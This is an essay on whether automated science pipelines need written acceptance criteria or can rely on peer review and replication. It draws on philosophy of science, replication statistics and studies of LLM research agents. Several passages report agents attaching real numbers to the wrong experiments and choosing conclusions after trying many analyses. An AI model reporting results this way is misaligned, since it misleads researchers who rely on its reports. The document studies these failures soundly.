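# Does an automated science system need explicit rules of scientific acceptability, or can it rely on peer review and replication?

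## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An automated science system is a machine or software pipeline that carries out several steps of research (hypothesis, experiment, analysis, write-up) with little or no human direction. Such systems can produce results faster than people can check them, so some person or procedure has to determine which results other researchers may rely on. In human science, peer review, replication and professional habits serve this purpose. Scientists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether these practices can also handle the output of machines, or whether somebody must write down the criteria for accepting a result.

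Suppose a pipeline tests 1,000 hypotheses and reports 60 as confirmed. It follows the common convention of calling a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). If ten of the hypotheses are true and the test catches all ten, about 50 of the 990 false ones will also pass by chance. The 60 reported results will then include ten true findings and about 50 false positives, with nothing in the report to distinguish them.

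An acceptance criterion is whatever determines which of the 60 enter the scientific record. It may be a codified rule, which is a written criterion clear enough that people who disagree about a result can still agree on whether it passes. It may also be an institutional filter, in which peer review, replication, reputation and later criticism sort results with no single written criterion.

### From the robot scientist to the language-model agent

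*The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) described Adam, a "robot scientist" that generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots. Adam worked on orphan enzymes, which biochemists believe yeast contains but whose genes nobody has identified. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to derive candidate genes for each orphan enzyme. For each candidate, it chose an experiment that compared the growth of a strain lacking the gene, given selected nutrients, with the growth of normal yeast. Robots ran the cultures, and programs extracted the growth curves and tested the differences for significance before the cycle began again. Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*, a paper on how to record such work in formal logic.

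The 2009 study covered only 20 hypotheses, so people could still check them by hand. Adam's experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. The team then purified the proteins that three of the genes encode, confirmed their function in direct enzyme tests, and searched the literature on all 20 genes.

Ross King, the first author of that study, has since sorted the field into classes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). Assistants work under close human direction, while agentic systems plan and run computational research in many steps. Self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments within a set domain. What King calls an "AI Scientist" also revises its hypotheses or theories in light of the results. All of these except the assistants count as automated science systems.

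Most recent agentic systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and code. Given a topic, they search the literature, propose an idea, write and run the code, analyse the output and draft a paper. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) reports that one system, FARS, completed 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026 without human intervention, at an average of $1,040 each. At that rate, about one paper every two and a quarter hours, nobody could give each paper the care that Adam's builders gave to 20 hypotheses.

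### The two places for a filter

A filter inside the loop steers the search by selecting which hypotheses the system tests and which results shape the next round. The builders of the robot Adam left many known facts out of its logical model. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the smaller model yielded only hypotheses that the robot's equipment could test. Scientific American reported that The AI Scientist, a pipeline that writes machine-learning papers, drops unoriginal ideas before it runs any experiment.

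A more elaborate example is *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which receives a dataset and no research question and searches for hypotheses that yield a large "Bayesian surprise". Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, define this quantity as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, a measure of how far an observation moves a belief. For a yes-or-no hypothesis with probability p before the data and q afterwards, it equals

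q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A change in the model's belief from 50% to 90% scores about 0.53 bits, while a change from 90% to 95% scores about 0.02, so the search moves away from results the model already rates as likely. In a human study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that were surprising by the model's score also surprised experts in the field. But because the score measures only the change in belief, a mislabelled column in the data could also produce a high score.

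A filter at the exit screens results as they reach people, such as a journal editor, a laboratory head or a team that wants to build on the finding. Some systems filter in both places. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a pipeline that discards rule-breaking solutions right after the experiment and later audits the finished paper against its code, data and references.

A mistake has different consequences in the two places. Gower and colleagues note that a language model can safely invent a hypothesis, because an experiment will test it. If the same model invents its grounds for preferring one theory to another, later steps may not catch the error. They also argue that builders must put values and an evaluation procedure into the software, or the loop will depend on human evaluation. A closed loop therefore always contains some acceptance criterion, either a threshold in the code or a preference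 that a language model has absorbed from human writing. Only the threshold is a codified rule. At the exit, people can still use rules, judgement or both.

### Three senses of "acceptable"

A claim can be acceptable because it is testable, because the evidence supports it well, or because it deserves attention. In practice, a claim can meet one of these standards and fail another.

A claim is testable, or what philosophers call falsifiable, if some possible observation would contradict it. All 1,000 hypotheses in the overnight run are testable, including the 990 false ones, but the 50 flukes lack good support. A claim can also have support and still add little. For six of Adam's 20 hypotheses, the literature search found that other researchers had already published strong evidence. Adam's database was incomplete, and its software had treated known enzymes as orphans. The team used the six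 hypotheses to check the method, but they were not discoveries.

Whether a claim deserves attention is the hardest of these to automate. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists novelty and impact among the goals that are hard to turn into a well-defined objective, because scientists' judgements of them vary. Krenn and Champion's project SciMuse tried to learn such judgements from data by asking more than 100 research group leaders in the Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found machine-generated research ideas. The project collected over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion write that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

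Reviewers often treat all of this as one thing, quality, and then look for a proxy, a measurable sign of something nobody can measure directly. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, shows why this does harm. She used a statistical model fitted to a body of psychology studies to estimate how much a reviewer gains from knowing that a result was significant, or that an exact repetition succeeded. Both facts helped with deciding whether the effect was large relative to the noise, but neither improved on prior knowledge for deciding whether the study had the direction of the effect right. A criterion therefore has to specify which component of quality it is for, because a proxy can be informative about one component but useless for another.

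### What the existing checks do

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few specialists to read a manuscript, criticise it and advise whether to publish it. They usually judge the text without repeating the experiment.

Reproducibility means getting the reported result again from the same data and code, while replication means testing the same claim again on new data. If a second team reruns the overnight run's code on the same data, all 60 confirmations should come back, including the 50 flukes. If the team instead collects fresh data for each of the 60, the ten true hypotheses should pass again (on the same generous assumption that the test misses none), but only two or three of the flukes will. Replication does not remove every error because, as Hullman notes, an effect that comes from faulty measurement can replicate very reliably.

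Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the analysis plan, with a date, before anyone sees the data. For the overnight run, it would record all 1,000 hypotheses. Readers could then see that the 60 successes came from 1,000 attempts and estimate how many of them luck would explain, which they couldn't do from 60 separate write-ups.

Hullman divides checks of this kind into two groups. Integrity filtering checks whether a work is what it claims to be: whether its references exist, its text is original, and its code produces its numbers. Epistemic filtering assesses how credible or valuable the work is as science. She places reproducibility under integrity filtering, and replication and preregistration under epistemic filtering, where she thinks the signs of credibility or value are far more open to dispute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) drew a similar line in its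 inspection of 117 machine-written papers. It checked integrity directly, on the ground that a reported number either matches the results file or does not, but treated novelty as inherently subjective and left it to the reviewers' scores.

Even integrity filtering is not fully mechanical, because someone has to choose how strict the check will be. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined the integrity failures of nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the files accepts almost all of them. A stricter program, which traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe, was seldom wrong when it certified a claim, but most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable. On a sample of the papers, a second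 automated judge passed twice as many as the official one.

Passing integrity checks is also weak evidence that the science is good. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine current agents each worked on 15 open research problems. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed every integrity check, and all 21 came from three of the agents. None of the 135 met all the requirements that scientists had set for the problems.

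### Why science may ask for more than belief requires

In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answers a version of the objection that all this is excessive and one should simply believe whatever the evidence makes probable. He defines rational evidence as anything more likely to turn up if a claim is true than if it is false. If a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence who runs crime in the city, the remark is strong evidence, and the friend would be foolish to insult the man named. But a court will not imprison anyone based on that remark. Yudkowsky argues that if courts did, they would at first catch many real criminals, but the power would attract abuse, and over time the prisons would fill with innocent people.

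Scientific evidence has its own standard. Yudkowsky wrote that he was wearing white socks at 8:33 p.m. on 18 August 2007. Readers may believe him, and he could testify to it, but the statement is not scientific because nobody else can run an experiment to check it. He describes science as a protected pool of especially reliable beliefs, made up of generalisations that people can verify without trusting an authority.

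The same reasoning applies to the 60 confirmations. The pipeline's operator may know the instruments well and have good grounds to believe hypothesis 37, but a stranger who reads the record ten years later has only what it contains. If an operator's private confidence were enough to enter a claim in the record, every operator could profess it, and could easily do so for each of the dozens of claims a machine produces in a night.

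Yudkowsky calls such standards pragmatic choices, and mentions proposals to lower the 0.05 threshold to 0.01 or 0.001. At 0.001, the 990 false hypotheses would yield about one fluke instead of 50, but some of the ten true ones might be missed. A community has to decide how to balance these two kinds of error. A commenter asked whether his definition would expel papers on a single supernova from astronomy journals. He replied that the observation itself is a historical fact, but that scientists use such data as evidence to form generalisations. He added that people would do better to argue openly about which standards serve society than to fight over what science really is. This supports debating the criteria in public, but leaves open whether the result should be a written rule or a shared practice.

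### An early statement of the dispute

Three years later a user named Silas posted a short note, *On Mechanizing Science (Epistemology?)*, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, to answer two critics. The economist Gene Callahan had told him that only people who wanted to reduce science to a mechanical procedure were part of the supposed revival of Bayesian methods, which use a fixed formula to update the probability of a claim as evidence comes in. The blogger Mencius Moldbug had attacked "algorithmists", who believe that one universal algorithm can replace all thinking.

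Silas saw two possible objections in such remarks. The first is that science cannot be mechanised, because nature is so complex that people will always have to adjust the procedure, which then is no longer mechanical. He disagreed with this objection but respected it. The second is that science should not be mechanised, because it belongs to a circle of recognised experts who want to keep their discretion and don't want outsiders to upstage them. He had only contempt for this objection. He admitted to some exaggeration, and the second objection can be put more strongly than he put it, since expert discretion may protect standards as well as status. His distinction is still useful, because evidence about what machines can do bears on whether science can be mechanised but cannot settle who should have the authority to accept results.

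One reader in the thread replied that science is already mechanised but people do not yet understand the mechanism. Another guessed that the task would be at least as hard as getting machines to handle natural language. Silas thought that sounded right, and added that one could already draw rough boundaries for an ideal mechanised science and place much existing work inside or outside them. Machines now write fluent prose, and the disagreement has continued.

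The debate has settled into three views. The first is that peer review, replication, reputation and later criticism already sort good results from bad and can do the same for machine-generated results. The second is that an automated system needs written acceptance criteria, because it will search very quickly for whatever its filters let through and cannot be trusted to follow a profession's unwritten standards. The third is that no list of rules, however long, can replace the judgement of people who know the field.

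## The view that scientific institutions can do the filtering

Supporters of this view believe that reliable knowledge comes from organised criticism among people with different interests, which works even if nobody has written down what makes a result acceptable. The best arguments for it come from the sociologist Robert Merton, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the philosophers David Hull and Helen Longino. All four wrote about human scientists, so their arguments apply to automated science systems only if machines can take part in the same institutions or reproduce them.

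### How criticism can work without a written criterion

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, set out four norms that scientists enforce on one another. "Universalism" requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", by which he meant common ownership of findings, forbids secrecy. "Disinterestedness" makes scientists answerable to their peers, whatever their private motives. "Organized skepticism" requires them to examine beliefs by evidence and logic before accepting them. Nobody had codified these norms, so Merton inferred them from scientists' habits and writings, and from their indignation when a colleague broke one. He wrote that scientists must judge claims by "preestablished impersonal criteria", but the only criteria he named were agreement with observation and with previously confirmed knowledge. Both are so general that colleagues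 still have to decide case by case whether a claim meets them.

Merton believed that science had almost no fraud, but he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He attributed the lack of fraud to policing by other experts, who can verify a scientist's results. Patients and clients can seldom check the work of a physician or a lawyer. He expected abuses where people make scientific claims directly to the public, outside the control of qualified peers.

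Checking another person's work takes time, and the norms alone do not explain why anyone would do it. Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, traced the motive to scientists' wish for credit, above all the credit they get when others use their work. Hull (1996) explained in *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* that scientists seldom test a result before they use it. If their own research then goes wrong, they look for the cause, and the citations in their papers lead them to the person responsible. Anyone whose career the error has hurt is likely to retaliate.

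Hull distinguished "lying", in which he included publishing careless work, from "stealing", which meant taking credit for someone else's. Lying hurts everyone who builds on the result, rather than a single victim, so scientists punish it more severely than stealing and it is rarer. His example was the psychologist Cyril Burt, whose colleagues were not much troubled while they thought he had only taken credit for his assistants' work. They became anxious when it began to appear that he had invented both the assistants and their data, because their own papers relied on those data.

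Hull also argued that scientists tend to accept findings that support their own research and to test findings that threaten it. A research group's allies may therefore miss its errors. The hardest tests come from its opponents, who have different assumptions and lose nothing if a finding is refuted. On this account, science can correct itself even if every scientist is biased, provided that they do not all have the same bias.

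The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the argument for it. *Are Scientists Agents in Scientific Change?*, a critique of the 1988 paper, reduces the mechanism to "credit" and "checking" and notes that Hull presented almost none of his data in that paper. He did cite an official of the US National Institutes of Health who reported 50 cases of serious fraud in 20,000 projects over five years, but that figure includes only detected cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), revised in 2025, objects that the threat to a scientist's reputation deters cheating only if detection is likely. Other researchers repeat only some experiments, and Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years. Hull conceded in 1996 that scientists get very little credit for replications but do get credit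 for finding mistakes. He also wrote that the system works only when individual and group interests coincide, and expected more impropriety as scientists made more money from their discoveries.

Critics also need some shared standard, and no scientist understands more than a small part of science. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) answered that each scientist can judge neighbouring fields as well as his own. These areas of competence overlap, so chains of mutual judgement connect astronomy to medicine and spread similar standards without a central authority. He compared research to assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who work in sight of one another can respond as soon as somebody fits a piece, whereas a director who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person could do.

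Polanyi named three standards that scientists apply to a contribution: plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject) and originality. The first two encourage conformity and the third encourages dissent, but he gave no formula for weighing them. His main example shows why he thought none was necessary. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring up to a hundred electron volts to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, yet none believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing.

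Rayleigh's paper might well have passed a checklist of sound method, so this is a good case for the institutional filter. But the physicists would have reacted the same way to a surprising result that was true. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, and he thought the risk worth taking to keep out "cranks and dabblers".

Longino was more worried about what a whole community takes for granted. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, argued that data never settle by themselves which theory is right. The data may be correlations, for example, while the hypothesis is about causes, and scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. People with different assumptions can read the same data as evidence for different hypotheses. Criticism can bring such assumptions into the open, but only in a community that meets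 four conditions:

1. It has public venues for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Its beliefs and theories change over time in response to the criticism.
3. Its members appeal to publicly recognised standards, which they may also criticise and revise.
4. Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters. Training and past record may still count.

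Longino's third condition, public standards, brings her closer than Polanyi to people who want written rules. But she doubted that any single virtue of a theory, such as simplicity, could serve as a criterion in every context. Her conditions can also be used to judge whether a particular agreement deserves trust. Agreement is weak evidence if nobody was in a position to object, or if objections could not have changed anything.

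### What an independent replication adds

The earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses assumed that ten were true and that the test never missed a true effect. Suppose instead that 100 are true and that the system's tests have a power of 0.8, meaning they detect 80% of true effects. The false-positive rate is still 5%. The system will report 80 true findings and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so a positive result has a 64% chance (80/125) of being true.

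A second team repeats all 125 tests on new data, with the same power and false-positive rate. On average, 64 of the 80 true findings pass again, but only 2.25 of the 45 false ones do. Of the findings that pass twice, 64/66.25, or about 97%, are true. The second round also rejects 16 true findings. Both teams used a written rule, the significance threshold, but the improvement came from applying it again to new data.

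This reasoning extends the argument of John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), that the chance of a finding being true depends on how likely it was beforehand, on the power of the study and on the threshold. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the general case. If at least r out of n independent studies succeed, the chance that the finding is true is

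R·B(1 − β, r, n) / [R·B(1 − β, r, n) + B(α, r, n)].

Here R is the odds that the hypothesis is true before any study, 1 − β is the power, α is the false-positive rate, and B(p, r, n) is the probability of at least r successes in n attempts when each succeeds with probability p. With odds of one to ten and a power of 0.8, three or more successes in ten studies give a 90% chance that the finding is true. Requiring only one success in ten lowers that chance to about 20%, because a false hypothesis has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Replication therefore works as a filter only if people also report the failures, which matters for a machine that can easily repeat a test until it passes.

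The 97% figure also assumes that errors in the second test are independent of errors in the first. If both teams used the same faulty instrument or analysis code, and false positives repeated half the time as a result, 22.5 false findings would pass again. The share of true findings among those that passed both tests would then fall to 64/86.5, or about 74%.

| Chance that a false positive repeats | True findings that pass twice | False findings that pass twice | Share that is true |
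|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| 20% | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| 50% | 64 | 22.5 | 74% |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | 64% |

In the last row, false findings repeat as often as true ones, so replication leaves the share of true findings at 64%. A third test raises the share to 99.8% if errors are independent, but only to 82% if false positives continue to repeat half the time.

Even a small bias can make replication much less reliable when true hypotheses are rare. Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008), in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, considered a search through 500,000 genetic variants of which 20 affect a trait. If a variant passes the first study and three of four follow-up studies confirm it, the chance that the association is real is about 31%, assuming 90% power and no bias. If bias turns a tenth of the results that should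 be negative into positive ones, the chance falls to 0.6%. An automated system that searches very widely faces a similar problem.

### Whether machines can be independent critics

Many copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, even though they might look like a large scientific community. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this on forecasting questions and found an average error correlation (ρ) of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. By a common formula, N correlated judges are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4. When ten agents traded forecasts in a market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

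Using models from several companies may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the same formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which complicates the comparison, and forecasting differs from reviewing an experiment. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025), a survey, argues that overlapping training text gives separate AI reviews of scientific work the same blind spots, and that the same assumptions influence which hypotheses the models propose.

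A more accurate critic may not make up for this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it. Noisier judges who err independently can do better as a group.

Defenders of institutions can reply that human laboratories share flaws too. Their scientists buy the same instruments, learn the same statistics and read the same journals. Hull wrote that each scientist is to some extent a prisoner of a conceptual system, and Rayleigh's critics all had the same idea of what was plausible. Defenders can also cite *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), which points out that high agreement does not prove that judges copy one another's errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each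 is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 45% on the hard half. Based on their overall accuracy of 70%, one would expect them to agree on 58% of the questions. They will agree on about 70%, even if neither influences the other and they have nothing in common.

This reply shows that correlated error is not limited to machines, and that the forecasting studies may overstate how much of it comes from shared training. It does not restore the 97%, because someone who relies on two critics needs to know how often both will miss the same error, whatever the cause. Human laboratories at least differ in equipment, funding and career interests, and some gain when others fail, whereas copies of one model differ in none of these respects unless somebody arranges it.

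Some variety arises even without different models. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on a dataset that 73 human research teams had already analysed to find out whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Over twenty runs, according to the paper's subtitle, the agents were diverse in method and consistent in their empirical results but vulnerable in interpretation. The paper distinguishes variety in analysis from discipline in drawing conclusions. An agent that tries many analyses and chooses its conclusion afterwards gives readers a variety of results but no independent check.

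### Submitting to institutions or imitating them

An automated system can use scientific institutions in two ways. Its operator can submit its results to journals, conferences and other laboratories, or its builder can add critic agents to the pipeline that act as reviewers and rivals.

When an automated system submits its results for peer review, critics who differ from it can examine them, including scientists who use other instruments and have a professional interest in proving it wrong. Merton's universalism, the principle that a claim should not be judged by its origin, supports this approach. Critics can also keep challenging the results for as long as anyone uses them.

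But Hull's mechanism works by punishing people, and a program has no career to lose. Its human operator may have one, if he or she signs the work and can answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in large human collaborations, where specialists cannot judge one another's methods and it is unclear who can vouch for the whole. In automated work, responsibility may become impossible to trace inside the system. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* notes that agents' intermediate steps rarely survive in a form people can inspect, so a user who traces an error to a paper may be unable to identify the component that caused it.

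Filtering submissions also depends on human time. Scientists keep up with the literature by trusting most of what they read, and they decide whom to trust by reputation. A new system has no reputation, and it can publish many papers before it earns a bad one. The Lancet took 12 years to retract the Wakefield paper. A machine working at the speed of the FARS system would write about 46,000 papers in that time.

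Critic agents inside the pipeline remove this bottleneck. They can examine every result before anyone outside sees it, and they can keep doing routine replications, which earn human scientists little credit. They mostly inherit the form of institutional criticism, with its reviews, replies and revisions, along with whatever standards the builder puts in the instructions. Hull thought that the severe tests came from outside a research group. By his account, critic agents are like the group's own members, since they work for the same operator as the agents they review and may run on the same model.

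Builders can supply some of the missing diversity. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes using reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each reviewer would record a judgement before seeing the others', and logs of which model did what would help people find correlated errors. These measures address premature agreement, but different model families may still share much of their training text. Longino's conditions are harder to meet, because one operator can overrule every critic in the pipeline and criticism has no lasting effect unless the builder lets it change the system's memory or training.

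An internal debate also ends when the pipeline finishes, before other researchers have tried to build on the result. The builder can reopen it when new evidence arrives, but someone outside the pipeline has to produce that evidence. Stakes are harder to reproduce, because a critic agent loses nothing by approving a bad paper unless the builder adds a penalty. To add one, the builder must specify in code what counts as an error and which test decides it, and that specification is already a codified rule.

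## The view that an automated system needs stated rules

Since every automated science system already has an acceptance criterion, people who favour stated rules want its builder to write the criterion down so that outsiders can check and object to it.

### The argument from computation

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A pipeline that keeps some results and drops others computes a function. It takes in a result, with whatever else the system knows about it, and puts out "keep" or "drop".
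2. If nobody has stated this function, nobody can inspect or correct it.
3. People should be able to inspect and correct whatever determines which results they rely on.
4. So somebody should state the function.

The claim that a pipeline computes a function is hard to deny because it is so weak. A program that decided which results to keep by tossing a coin would also compute a function, with the toss as an extra input. The function need not be sensible, or short enough to write in a sentence.

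A faulty filter in a fast pipeline will pass the same kind of error hundreds of times while critics deal with the first few cases. Defenders of institutions might question whether the filter needs correcting, since later criticism can correct the results, but that depends on results arriving slowly.

The weak step is the claim that nobody can inspect or correct an unstated function. Suppose a builder trains a reviewer model on thousands of past decisions by human referees. The model's parameters specify a function exactly, but nobody has written a criterion. The builder could announce the rule "accept every paper that this model scores above 6". People who disagreed about a paper could then agree on whether it passed, but only by running the model, and they could not learn from the score what was right or wrong with the paper.

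People can still learn something about such a model by testing it. Suppose the human referees accepted 60% of papers with a significant result and only 20% of equally careful papers without one. The model will learn to favour significance, because doing so improves its predictions. A researcher who suspects this can give it pairs of papers that differ only in whether the result is significant, and retrain it if the scores differ. But retraining may disturb other verdicts, and researchers probably won't run the test unless they already suspect the preference. If the preference were written down as a rule, any reader would see it.

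The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that people can check and repair a written criterion more easily than a learned one. It leaves open whether anyone can put a good criterion into words.

### Debate and the "mechanistic principle"

A commenter in an online discussion of academic science argued more broadly that peer review is only debate with some added formality, and that debate does not lead people to the truth. In the commenter's view, physics and chemistry succeed because experiments give them a "mechanistic principle" for choosing between theories, which does not depend on who argues best. The commenter doubted that the traditional method could justify theories in economics, nutrition or medicine, and wanted researchers to first ask which questions have answers that such a principle can evaluate.

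Another participant asked for one historical discovery that came from this method alone. The commenter named Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, and explained that only the choice between theories has to be mechanistic. People may invent theories however they like. They may even choose badly for a while, as long as somebody can later use the principle to prove them wrong. One reader objected to choosing questions this way, because curiosity is an important motive for research and often leads people to discover something they weren't looking for. The same reader thought a mechanistic principle could answer many boring questions and some worth caring about.

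The starlight example was less mechanical than the commenter implied. Cowles (2021) recalls in *The Machine Stops*, a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Strevens, that the astronomer who tested the prediction, Arthur Eddington, badly wanted Einstein to be right. Eddington based some crucial assumptions on partly subjective grounds, which he left out of his published account. In the book, Strevens tries to explain how science can succeed even though the people who run its tests are this partisan.

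### Strevens's iron rule

In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Strevens attributes the success of science to the "iron rule of explanation," which requires scientists to settle their disagreements by empirical tests. To decide between two hypotheses, they carry out an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain and the other cannot. A hypothesis explains an outcome if scientists can derive the outcome from the hypothesis's causal principles, even if nobody knows why those principles hold. For example, Newton derived the motions of the planets and the tides from gravity without explaining what causes gravity.

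The iron rule applies only to official argument, in journals and conference proceedings. In private, scientists may favour a theory because it is beautiful or suits their religion. Strevens compares the rule to a speech code, because it fixes what counts as evidence but not how much the evidence proves. In the chapter *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, he imagines a dispute between a Capulet, who explains heat with a single fluid, and a Montague, who needs both heat and a separate heat radiation. Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not posit two things where one will do, favours the Capulet's theory. But the iron rule does not settle how much weight the maxim deserves, which is a matter of opinion.

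The rule excludes good reasons as well as bad ones. Another chapter, *The Supremacy of Observation*, describes William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who proposed the word "scientist". In his 1837 history of the sciences, Whewell concluded from fossils that new forms of life had replaced old ones several times. He believed God had created the new forms and considered theology a reliable source of knowledge about nature. Yet he insisted that theology "must never be allowed to influence our physics or our geology", and kept his thoughts about God's plan for a theological book. Strevens compares this to two children who search separately for a lost dog and never tell each other where neighbours have seen it.

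Strevens agrees that such a rule looks irrational. He thinks it works because rival theories often differ only in small details of what they predict, and most people find small details boring. By the fifth century, thinkers had proposed almost every possible arrangement of the earth, the planets and the sun, but had little ability to tell which was right. But people like to win arguments, and if only evidence counts, ambitious people will spend years on tedious measurements to get it. Journals preserve the results with as little interpretation as possible, so later scientists with different opinions can use them, and eventually one theory explains so much more than its rivals that almost everyone accepts it. Strevens writes that even without better instruments, Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations of the planets would have been enough to support the new physics of gravity.

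One objection to the iron rule is that an automated system that followed it to the letter would have to ignore proof checkers, even though formal proof gives mathematicians a reliable route to truth without observation. A formal proof convinces people who distrust its author because they can check each step, and software can now do the checking. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call proof checkers the purest case of verification in machine research, since the checker accepts or rejects a proof without relying on a model's opinion.

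A related objection is that scientists could compete to find convincing evidence of any kind and reward whoever made the most progress. The best reply is that scientists have their own interests, and nobody can tell whether a colleague who praises a vague argument is being honest or self-serving. Experiments with clear predictions leave less room for self-serving praise, and proofs leave even less. The reply therefore supports a rule that admits whatever outsiders can check, rather than one that admits only observation.

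Cowles worries that science may suffer because the rule leaves scientists' motives out of their publications, and he suggests that this could partly explain science's problems with reproducibility. He also complains that Strevens describes the rule without saying what to do about its effects. The rule would also let the operator of the earlier pipeline publish its 60 confirmations and leave out the 940 failures, since each paper would report a real test.

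The rule may also be too weak. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky recalls that at eighteen he had a bad theory and made sure it had testable consequences, which was all the traditional ideal of science required. A scientist who thinks of an experiment, performs it and accepts the result has obeyed the rules, even if the hypothesis was never worth testing. Probability theory is stricter. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, then a woman who tests positive has a 7.5% chance of having cancer, and any other figure is wrong. Yudkowsky still sees a good reason for the laxer standard, since a single mistake in a long chain of probabilistic reasoning can lead to any conclusion, whereas a later experiment will usually expose a bad theory.

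A pipeline can easily adopt one part of the iron rule. Its language model may get hypotheses from anywhere, provided that only tests count toward accepting them. But the rule works on people because they want to win, so a builder has to create the same pressure in a program by making new tests the only way for a result to pass. The builder also has to decide how much evidence is enough, because a pipeline can't take its next step without an answer, while human scientists can leave the question open for decades as opinions converge.

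### A rule that a machine can run

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system that has such an answer. They called it POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to try to refute their hypotheses. A user gives it a hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling molecule of the immune system), and a limit on false positives. The null hypothesis is that the gene has no such effect. The system then repeats four steps:

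1. A language-model agent proposes something measurable that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, such as no correlation between two genes' activity.
2. A second model rates how strongly the null hypothesis implies it, and discards the test if the rating is too low.
3. A third agent writes and runs the code for the test and reports a p-value.
4. A formula turns the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product is large enough, the system rejects the null hypothesis and accepts the user's hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a maximum number.

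The system tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the user's hypothesis, so a run can validate the user's hypothesis or fail to validate it, but never refute it.

An e-value is a nonnegative number that would average at most 1 over many repetitions if the null hypothesis were true. One can think of it as the return on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large return is evidence against the hypothesis.

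Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If every bet returns at most one dollar per dollar on average, whatever happened before, the product also averages at most 1. It can therefore reach 20 in at most 5% of runs. If it reached 20 in 6% of them, a gambler who started with one dollar and stopped at that point would average at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 dollars, more than the limit of 1. In general, if the null hypothesis is true, the product reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α.

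This guarantee holds however many tests the system runs and whenever it stops. Ordinary significance tests do not provide it. By the earlier replication formula, a false hypothesis has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests at the 5% level.

To get from a p-value to an e-value, Huang and colleagues used the formula e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. For κ = 0.5 this is 0.5/√p. When the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1, as the definition requires. Three tests with p-values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.1 would give these results:

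| Test | p-value | e-value (0.5/√p) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
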